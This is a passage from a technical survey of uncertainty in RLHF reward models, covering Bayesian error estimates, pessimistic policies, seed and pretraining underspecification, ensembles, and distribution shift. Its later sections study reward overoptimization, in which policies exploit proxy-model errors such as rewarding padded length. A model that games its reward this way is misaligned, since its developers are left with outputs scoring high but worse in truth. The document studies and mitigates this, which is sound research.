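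*RewardUQ* applies the formula to the features of a single response, but comparisons give information only about differences between responses' features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in every comparison, so the data can't determine its weight. As the prior weakens, the uncertainty of the first response's score grows without limit, while the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores stays bounded. They solve this by subtracting a reference vector from every response's feature vector, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

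*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) goes beyond the last layer by using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the pretrained weight matrices fixed and add to each a product of two thin, trainable matrices. After ordinary training, a Laplace approximation treats the adapter weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with the inverse of the curvature matrix H as their covariance. The method estimates the variance of a new response's score as gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights. For a linear head, g is the feature vector. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, gives the same formula.

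This method leaves training unchanged and needs no separate validation set, but the full matrix H is impractically large. Rank-8 adapters on a model with 7 billion parameters have about 6 million trainable weights, so H would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues keep one block per layer, write each block as a product of two smaller matrices, and compress the larger one. Scoring also takes more computation, because every new response needs a gradient.

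*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters, trained on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and lowered each proxy score by a multiple of its standard deviation or variance. Without this penalty, the gold score of the selected response eventually fell as the number of responses to choose from grew. The penalty reduced this overoptimization considerably, and adding it to an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. These results show that the variance can be useful, but not that it is accurate, because the test used a very small proxy and a gold model in place of people.

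Their formula for the ensemble also assumes that the members' errors are independent, so that averaging n members divides the variance by n. The members started from different adapter weights and saw the data in different orders, but they learned from the same comparisons. In the linear example, five such models have identical errors, so the formula would give the long response a standard error of 0.85 when the correct value is still 1.90. The multiplier on the penalty is tunable, so this mistake may not have hurt the selection results, but it would matter to anyone who read the formula's output as an error bar.

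### A guarantee for pessimistic policies

Standard errors matter most when a policy chooses responses by their scores. Suppose people slightly dislike padding, so that the true b is −0.1, and the developer has the original 1,000 comparisons. The fitted b is positive in about 44% of such datasets, and a policy that maximizes the predicted score will then pad its answers as much as it can. If it first subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the predicted gain, it will pad in only about 2% of datasets.

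Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear rewards. Their pessimistic algorithm builds a set of weights that are plausible given the data. For each policy, it finds the plausible weights that give that policy the lowest average reward relative to a reference vector v. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true reward of this policy falls short of the best possible by no more than

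C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖.

Here C is a constant, d is the number of features, and n is the number of comparisons. γ is a lower bound on p(1 − p), λ is a small regularization term, and B is the largest allowed size of the weight vector. Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the training pairs, and φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses.

The square root shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The other term, coverage, measures how far the best responses lie from the reference in directions where the training pairs rarely differ. In the example, where Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the coverage term is about 1.4 if the best responses differ from the reference by (1, 0.1) and about 30 if they differ by (1, 3). Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change this term.

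The data only need to cover the good responses, because a pessimistic policy avoids bad ones whose scores are uncertain. Even if the best responses are unlike anything in the data, the pessimistic policy is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

Choosing by the fitted reward alone has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which this choice loses at least 0.1 points on average, whatever the number of comparisons, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same limit on the coverage term, so every method's worst-case loss depends on coverage.

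The bound is less useful as a number, because the proof leaves C unspecified and 1/γ is about 150 if reward gaps can reach 5 points. Zhu and colleagues add that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

### Labelers who differ in reliability

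The information matrix above treats every labeler as equally reliable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets reliability depend on what the developer knows about the labeler. Its model multiplies the reward gap by a number s, so a labeler prefers A to B with probability σ(s × gap). When s = 0, the labeler is guessing, and when s is negative, the labeler tends to pick the worse response.

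For a known s, each comparison adds p(1 − p)s²zzᵀ to the information about the reward. In a near-tie, a labeler with s = 2 provides as much information as four labelers with s = 1. A labeler with s = −1 provides as much as one with s = 1, because predictably wrong answers are still informative. In practice s is unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate it together with the reward and subtract a correction from the information matrix, which widens the confidence intervals.

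In simulations with three reward features and 600 comparisons, the researchers' 95% intervals contained the true reward about 95% of the time. With 200 comparisons, coverage was between 92% and 94%. The researchers generated the labels from the same model they fitted, so these simulations test the mathematics more than the assumptions.

They then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Estimated reliability was higher among people aged 55 to 64 than in the baseline group, and lower among people who were unsure whether they had used language models directly. But the model assumes that all labelers share one reward function and differ only in how closely they follow it, so a careful labeler with unusual tastes will look unreliable. If half the labelers like length and half dislike it, no value of s can represent both groups, because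 s scales the weight on quality along with the weight on length.

To compare two responses, Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two scores, on the grounds that different language models wrote the responses. This is a mistake because both scores depend on the same fitted weights and so share much of their error. For two 300-word responses with qualities 1 and 0, and the original H, adding the variances gives a standard error of 2.68 for the difference between the scores. The correct value is 0.06, because the equal lengths cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Intervals that are too wide turn real differences into ties. This may partly explain the 50.4% win rate in their comparison of two language models, which counted ties as half a win.

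They also tested the intervals in best-of-n sampling by choosing the response whose interval had the highest lower limit. A separate gold reward model scored these pessimistic choices higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered four versions of best-of-n at five values of n. For ordinary best-of-n, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%. They report no error bars for these gains.

### Fixed features

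All these standard errors rest on the assumptions that the features are fixed and that some weighting of them reproduces the true reward. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) object that uncertainty sets like Zhu and colleagues' account only for the finite sample of comparisons, not for uncertainty about the representations learned in pretraining.

Suppose that, in the example, a second pretrained network has a single feature t = q + ℓ, something like apparent thoroughness, instead of separate features for quality and length. The training pairs differ so little in length that this network fits them almost as well as the first. Its fitted weight on t is about 0.99, with a standard error of 0.06. For the long response, t differs by 4, so the predicted gap is about 3.96, with a standard error of 0.25. The true gap is 1, so the prediction is wrong by about 12 standard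 errors. Four times the data would halve the standard error but would not correct the prediction.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound assumes a fixed φ, and they leave open how to build valid bounds when fine-tuning changes the features. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, note that theoretical work on this problem still typically assumes fixed, known features. They analyze a simplified network that first has to learn the one direction in its input on which the reward depends. The number of samples it needs for this grows with the dimension of the input, and fixed-feature bounds don't include these samples. Their analysis uses noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, so the rates don't carry over directly to reward models trained with Bradley–Terry.

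Given Eisenstein and colleagues' objection, we can't infer from a narrow interval that a score is correct. The formulas may still be right about sampling error, which is all they are meant to measure. A wide interval is still a good reason for caution, because it means that the comparisons leave the score undetermined even if the features are right.

The objection doesn't justify replacing the formulas with an ensemble of reward models built on one pretrained network, because those models start from the same representations. Eisenstein and colleagues call for methods that account for a response's distance from the training data, and the linear formula does this within its feature space. In the example, the standard error is 6.3 for a response 1,000 words longer than its competitor, and it keeps growing with length.

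A Laplace approximation on an adapter partly addresses the objection, because adapter weights can change the features as well as how the last layer combines them. But it covers only small changes around one trained model, which is still built on a single pretrained network.

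## Uncertainty from random seeds and pretraining

Two developers can train reward models on the same comparisons with the same architecture, reach the same accuracy on held-out pairs, and still get different reward functions. This is called underspecification, where many models fit the training distribution equally well but behave differently outside it. More comparisons of the same kind reduce sampling error but not underspecification, because they can't distinguish between models that already predict those comparisons equally well.

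In the toy example where quality and length always rise together, training changes the weights a and b by the same amount, so a − b keeps its starting value. Suppose the random seed sets the starting weights. A run that starts with a − b = 0.6 ends at a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, while a run that starts with a − b = −0.4 ends at a = 0.3 and b = 0.7. Both models fit the training and held-out pairs equally well, but 300 words of padding add 0.6 points to the first model's score and 2.1 to the second's.

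Resampling the comparisons doesn't reveal uncertainty from the starting weights if every run starts from the same ones. Changing only the random seed can miss sampling error, so a developer who wants to detect both kinds of uncertainty has to vary the comparisons and the seed.

In a real network, the finetuning seed controls several things. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) studies language models, not reward models, and trains them with low-rank adapters. Its seed sets the starting values of one adapter matrix and the order of the training data. Everything else was fixed, so any spread in results came from training. That spread was roughly twice as large as the error bar usually reported, which doesn't cover variation between runs.

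### What finetuning inherits

A reward model normally starts as a pretrained language model with a new output layer, so it inherits the pretrained model's features. Suppose one pretrained network represents quality q on twice the scale of length ℓ, with features (2q, ℓ), and another does the reverse, with features (q, 2ℓ). Finetuning then trains only the last layer, starting from zero, on the pairs in which quality and length rise together. The feature with twice the scale also gets twice the weight, so it has four times the influence on the reward. The first network's reward is r = 0.8q + 0.2ℓ, and the second's is r = 0.2q + 0.8ℓ.

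If the last layer starts from small random weights instead of zero, runs on the same network will differ slightly. Say the bonus for 300 words of padding has a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs, around an average of 0.6 on one network and 2.4 on the other. The variance of a score splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between networks of their average score + average variance between finetuning runs on one network.

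If the two networks are equally plausible, the first term is 0.81 and the second is 0.01. A finetune ensemble, whose members share one pretrained network, estimates only the second term. It would put the standard deviation of the padding bonus at 0.1 points, while the full standard deviation is about 0.9.

Gleave and Irving's ensembles performed poorly, and they suspected this was because all the members came from one pretrained model. Testing that explanation requires several networks that differ only in their pretraining seed.

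### The 25-model experiment

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained their own networks using T5, a text-to-text architecture from Google, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they ran pretraining five times on the same web corpus, changing only the seed. The seed determined the starting weights and, because no run got through the whole corpus, which text the network was trained on. They then finetuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

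Two of the tasks, TL;DR (the Reddit summaries described earlier) and Helpfulness (replies by a digital assistant), used human comparisons. The third, XSum/NLI, rewarded news summaries for being consistent with the article. Its reward models learned from labels on individual examples instead of comparisons.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on TL;DR (standard deviation 0.8 percentage points), 69.2% on Helpfulness (0.6) and 91.3% on XSum/NLI (0.5). The highest standard deviation at any size was 1.2 points, on XSum/NLI.

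The reward models agreed much less about which response was best. The table shows how often two of them picked the same response out of 16. Random picks would match about 6% of the time.

| Size | TL;DR, same pretraining | TL;DR, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
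| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Pairs of models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time in every case. Pairs that shared a pretrained network disagreed less, but the gap narrowed with size, mainly because these pairs agreed less as the models got larger. Finetuning seeds therefore account for more of the disagreement in the 3-billion-parameter models than in the small ones.

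Reward models can pick different responses without giving them very different rewards, since the top two may be almost tied, so comparing scores is more informative. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, the average gain over a single random summary was 2.21 points by its own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models finetuned from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 when scored by models finetuned from networks pretrained with different seeds. So about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared with a new finetuning seed, and another 13% with a new pretraining seed. The remaining 76% isn't necessarily real, because all the models learned from the same comparisons and may share mistakes.

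The researchers also tracked disagreement between reward models during reinforcement learning on TL;DR. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining than for pairs with the same pretraining. Part of the fall may have occurred because the policy's five summaries became more alike, which would make any ranking of them less stable. But that would affect both kinds of pair, so it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

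These results suggest that an earlier test at Anthropic was too optimistic. Researchers there trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to check it. The gap between the two models' scores grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate the problem because both reward models shared the same pretraining data.

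### What averaging achieved

If reward models make different mistakes, their average should be harder to exploit. Eisenstein and colleagues compared single models with five-member finetune ensembles and five-member pretrain ensembles. Each member of a pretrain ensemble has a separate pretraining run. A larger T5 reward model then judged the selected response against one from the unoptimized policy.

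With 3-billion-parameter reward models choosing among 64 TL;DR summaries, the average of a pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of these comparisons, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. On Helpfulness, with 32 responses to choose from, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, respectively.

The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it was evaluating, so it might have shared their errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a language model, PaLM 2, prompted to pick the better response. Single models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles did significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness.

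Under reinforcement learning, which optimizes harder, the benefit of separate pretraining depended on model size. With 770-million-parameter reward models on TL;DR, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 raised the judge's score from 1.85 to 2.04 for a pretrain ensemble. It lowered the score from 1.66 to 1.56 for a finetune ensemble and from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single model, which means both were overoptimized. With 3-billion-parameter models and the weaker penalty, the two ensembles scored 2.37 and 2.36, well above the single model's 1.73. With the smallest models, even the pretrain ensemble was overoptimized.

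On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble improved only slightly on single models. The researchers conjecture that rewarding factual consistency leads every model to the same simple strategy of favoring very short summaries. No ensemble prevented this exploit or several others in the paper.

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) helps explain both the gains and their limit. As the number of averaged reward models grows, a policy trained on the average approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward, provided the errors are unbiased. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share. In the toy example, averaging more and more finetuning runs on the first network gives b = 0.2, and averaging over both networks gives b = 0.5. If people don't care about length, both averages are wrong, and the average over both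 networks is further from the truth. The advantage of the broader ensemble is that its members visibly disagree about padding.

### Retraining with new seeds

Training the reward model several times directly estimates the effect of finetuning seeds. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same 50,000 or so comparisons. For preferred responses in four RewardBench categories, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4. The score gap between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially across models, so the models differed by more than a constant offset.

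The disagreement that Banerjee and colleagues found is weaker evidence about retraining than it first appears. They trained one reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2B, and attached nine more output layers to it. They then froze the rest of the network and trained the ten output layers, which have 20,480 weights in total. Linear layers trained to convergence on the same features should agree wherever the data cover those features, but these layers were trained for only half a pass through the data. At the learning rate used, about 2,060 steps can move a weight by roughly 0.02 at most, which is about the usual size of a random starting weight in such a layer. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from unfinished training, and none of it comes from different features, since all ten layers share the same ones.

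Training the first model took 51 hours on four GPUs, and training the ten output layers took 7. Training ten full models instead would have taken about 510 hours.

### Comparing reward models built on different base models

Researchers working with current models usually vary the base model, the pretrained network on which the reward model is built, rather than the pretraining seed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, and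 the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

When a question asked for something good, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. This pattern held across 54 versions of the prompts. The original language models' probabilities for these words showed the same difference before any reward training.

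To rule out differences in data and training, Christian and colleagues finetuned reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a gap remained between these models and ones built on Alibaba's Qwen.

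The base model thus acts somewhat like the prior in a Bayesian linear head. It determines the reward where the comparisons provide little information, and more data can override it, at least on some questions. Ordinary preference data probably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the test covers a case where pretraining should have a strong influence. The controlled runs used fixed seeds, so they can't show how much a single gap would vary between runs. But a difference that recurs across ten public models and two datasets is unlikely to be due to the seed.

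Base models also differ in ability, which complicates the comparison. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. Within each size group, the best base model beat the Llama 3 default on RewardBench by 3% to 14%. In Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen outperformed 70-billion-parameter Llama-based ones at judging mathematics. If a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model disagree about a proof, the cause may be that one of them is worse at mathematics. Strictly, underspecification requires models to be equally accurate on the training distribution. The T5 experiment came close to meeting this condition, but a mixture of base models often doesn't meet it.

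None of these newer studies repeats the crossed design of the T5 experiment, which used several pretraining runs and several finetuning runs on each. It is therefore still uncertain how much the pretraining seed alone would affect a reward model built on a current network.

### Cost, and models from other developers

Few groups have enough compute to repeat pretraining with different seeds. For a given network, training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If pretraining uses 10 trillion tokens and finetuning a reward model uses 100 million, one more pretraining seed takes about 100,000 times as much compute as one more finetuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained networks for others to reuse, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters.

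A larger single model may also be a better use of the money. In the T5 results for TL;DR, a pretrain ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models won 85.0% of comparisons with the unoptimized policy, and a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3%. On Helpfulness, the ensemble did slightly better, at 79.2% against 77.9%, but it has more parameters in total and needed five pretraining runs. The single model gives no measure of disagreement, however, so a developer who wants a warning about bad scores has a reason to prefer the ensemble.

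Using public models from different developers avoids the cost of pretraining. These models differ in architecture, training text and later training, so they could vary more than networks that differ only in their seed. But models from different developers can share a pretraining run. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Nous Research's Hermes 3 and the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 8B all start from the same pretrained Llama network. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Llama 3 models underlay half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024, so an ensemble taken from the top of that leaderboard could easily have been, in effect, a finetune ensemble.

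Mixing base models can also make a reward harder to use. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy by reinforcement learning with 17 different reward models. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored well on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy, even though Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same pretrained network. They tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, because other combinations are complicated to implement. They also used each reward model on its own, and an average over several base models might behave better.

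Training may exploit errors in an averaged reward even when the evaluators come from four separate developers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with a reward averaged over judgements by Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average reward kept rising. The evaluators were prompted language models, not reward models trained on comparisons. One of them was also the model in training, which could have learned to approve its own answers, so the result doesn't show that the other three shared its mistakes.

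Whether models from different developers are a fair substitute for new pretraining seeds comes down to how strongly their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the effective number of independent models in an ensemble of J members, assuming equal error variances and an average correlation of ρ:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Five models with ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.4, to about 1.9. Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that large models from different families tend to fail on the same items, so a developer can't assume that ρ is low just because the models come from different families. Estimating ρ requires responses whose quality is known from a source other than the ensemble.

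## Distribution shift between training responses and policy outputs

Optimization changes the policy's outputs, so reward model errors that were harmless on ordinary responses can start to matter. The outputs may differ from the training responses in ways that the comparisons barely cover, and the model that best fit the training responses may fit the new outputs poorly. Even among ordinary responses, choosing the highest-scoring response favors those the reward model overrates.

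### How far optimization moves the outputs

The exp(reward/β) reweighting that results from a KL penalty can move the policy far from the reference policy. Suppose responses are equally good and differ only in length. Let ℓ be a response's length minus the reference policy's average, in hundreds of words, and suppose that under the reference policy ℓ is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. If the reward model gives one point per hundred words, reweighting by exp(ℓ/β) moves the average of ℓ from 0 to 0.25/β and leaves the standard deviation at 0.5. With β = 0.1, the average response becomes 250 words longer. That is five standard deviations, so the reference policy writes a response at least that long only about once in 3.5 million attempts.

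Best-of-n sampling can't move the outputs this far with any practical n. A response can win only if one of the n draws produces it, so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit. The paper's counterexample to treating the formula as exact has two equally likely responses. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better one almost every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws rarely contain repeats. If no response has a probability above one in a million, it is off by at most 0.002 at n = 32, but one-word answers can easily exceed that probability.

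### Too little data, or the wrong kind of model

The standard errors calculated earlier are large for poorly covered directions, and optimization turns them into a bias. If chance makes the weight on length too high, the policy writes longer answers, and if chance makes it too low, the policy avoids them, so it favors answers whose reward is overestimated. More comparisons shrink this error.

Misspecification is different because more comparisons of the old kind don't help. Suppose the true value of extra length is ℓ − ℓ²/4, which rises up to 200 extra words (ℓ = 2) and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. Among the reference policy's responses, the best line has a slope of about 1 and is nearly right, with an error of 0.06 points at ℓ = 0.5. At ℓ = 3, the line predicts 3 points, but the true value is 0.75. The reward model therefore predicts that 95% of people will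 prefer the longer response to one of average length, when only 68% do.

The table follows a policy as it optimizes this line.

| Average extra length | KL divergence | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 0 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 100 words | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 200 words | 8 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 300 words | 18 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 400 words | 32 | 4 | −0.06 |

Up to 200 words, the policy improves. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the true reward falls back to where it started.

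A straight line fitted to the outputs at 300 words would have a slope of −0.5 and would push the policy to write less. Each line is the best fit to its own responses, but no single line fits both sets. A neural network can fit a curve, so a real reward model might fit both sets if its training data included long answers. From the old data alone, a developer can't tell whether the network is unable to represent the curve or just wasn't trained on the part where it turns down.

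### Selection among ordinary responses

Optimization also selects for errors already present in the training distribution. Suppose each response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A test on random responses would show no bias, because the errors average zero. But the highest of 32 scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.93 points. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average about half of that score, 1.46 points, is error. The other half is the response's true quality, which would average 2.07 if the reward model were perfect.

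*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule for normally distributed quality and error. The real share of the winner's advantage is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

This share doesn't depend on n, so the true reward keeps rising with n, only more slowly than the score.

Rare large errors can make the selected response worse as n grows. Suppose the reward model is exactly right except on one response in 1,000, which it overrates by 10 points. The highest-scoring of n responses then has an average quality of about 2.0 for n = 32 and 2.3 for n = 100, but only 1.4 for n = 1,000. A sample of 1,000 usually contains an overrated response, which is selected whatever its quality. Selection alone can therefore cause overoptimization, even when every response comes from the reference policy.

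### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Its gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

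With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score's gain:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, β is a fitted coefficient, not the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gain in true reward in the length example has the same shape. It equals d(0.71 − 0.125d), which peaks at d = 2.83, or a KL divergence of 8. Fitting a straight line to a curve is therefore enough to produce this pattern, although the match can't show that real reward models fail for that reason.

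The researchers attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and the coefficient α to selection of noise, and the coefficient β mostly to failures outside the training distribution. Larger proxies had smaller β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

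A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score that reinforcement learning reached at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of optimization under the two methods.

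*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' win rates, and policies with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* fills in the role of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, its theory limits the achievable gain to roughly

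σ√(2 min(K, log M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Moving far from the reference policy is useless if the data can't identify better responses, and more data are useless if the policy can't move. In the experiments, which used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew about as √log M. Taken at face value, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only a quarter, and ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The exact form is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M. The theory also assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, which makes it more pessimistic than a model that generalizes well would deserve.

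### Errors that remain with unlimited data

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze overoptimization as misspecification combined with distribution shift. Let L(θ) be the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model θ on pairs of responses from the current policy. Training gives a model θ̂ from a finite set of comparisons between the reference policy's responses. With unlimited comparisons of that kind, training would give θ_ref. The model that minimizes the loss on the current policy's outputs is θ_pol. The excess loss of the trained model on those outputs is then

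L(θ̂) − L(θ_pol) = [L(θ̂) − L(θ_ref)] + [L(θ_ref) − L(θ_pol)].

The first bracket is sampling error, which goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, provided the reference policy's responses determine the model. The second bracket does not depend on the number of comparisons. It is zero if the same model is best on both sets of responses, as it would be if the model class contained the true reward. In the length example, θ_ref has a slope of 1 and θ_pol, for outputs at 300 extra words, has a slope of −0.5, so the second bracket is positive. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and reinforcement learning.

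A theoretical analysis by Fluri and colleagues (2025) shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that the policy's true reward falls far short of the best achievable. Suppose, for example, that one response in 10,000 has a true reward of −2 but a reward model score of 10, while all others have a true reward and a score of 0. The average error is only 0.0012 points. Optimizing the policy against this score with a KL penalty of β = 1 makes the bad response e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, so it makes up 69% of the optimized policy's outputs. The average true reward falls from nearly 0 to −1.4.

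For the simplified networks described earlier, Higuchi and colleagues bound the true reward that a policy loses because its reward model is imperfect. The loss is at most

(2/β) × M × D × error.

Here M is the largest absolute reward. The error is a root-mean-square error, ignoring any constant offset, on responses reweighted toward high rewards. D measures how poorly those responses cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. Halving β doubles the first factor and can also increase D, so a small β requires a more accurate reward model. Higuchi and colleagues suggest choosing β from the range where the bound stays tolerable. The bound doesn't include the average error on the reference policy's responses, and the example of the rare bad response shows that a low average error can't replace the reweighted error.

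### Estimating the shift from probabilities

A developer can estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference policies give each response. This needs no labels, but a single average doesn't show how much the shift affects reward. The KL divergence can be large because of wording changes unrelated to reward, and a small, targeted change can matter a great deal.

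Importance weights show which training comparisons still resemble the policy's outputs. The weight of a pair is

w = π(A)π(B) / (π_ref(A)π_ref(B)).

Multiplying each training loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss on pairs from the current policy. This needs no new labels, because people's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. In the length example, enough weighted comparisons would change the slope from 1 to −0.5.

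Reweighting the comparisons to match the policy's outputs can leave too little effective data. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each comparison's weight, estimates how many equally weighted comparisons would be as informative. For a best-of-32 policy, 10,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 38. In the length example, with a shift of only 100 words, they have an effective sample size of about three.

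Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurate estimates need about exp(KL) samples. The KL divergence for a pair is twice that of a single response, so a divergence of 8 per response requires about exp(16) ≈ 9 million comparisons. The effective sample size is usually a stricter test because it depends on squared weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, large weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) gives corresponding conditions for both measures.

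An effective sample size calculated from data can also be far too high. A sample of 1,000 reference responses has about a 90% chance of missing the response that made up one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs and 69% of the optimized policy's. When the sample misses it, all the observed weights are equal, and the calculated effective sample size is the full 1,000, when the correct figure is about 0.2. However, the observed weights then average 0.31, when they should average 1. Language models provide exact probabilities, so a developer can check this average and find that the sample is missing something.

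### Retraining with importance weights

Ackermann and colleagues use these weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. They train the policy until it converges on the current reward model, refit the reward model to the original comparisons with new weights, and repeat. They also move the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy, reasoning that the refitted model is most accurate on that policy's outputs. They prove that the weighted model's sampling error on the current outputs approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. But the bound on this error is proportional to the largest weight, so a maximum weight of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as a maximum weight of 1 for the same guarantee.

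The first test of the method was a two-dimensional problem, with a reward model that had only four hidden units. Under standard training, the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum after three stages.

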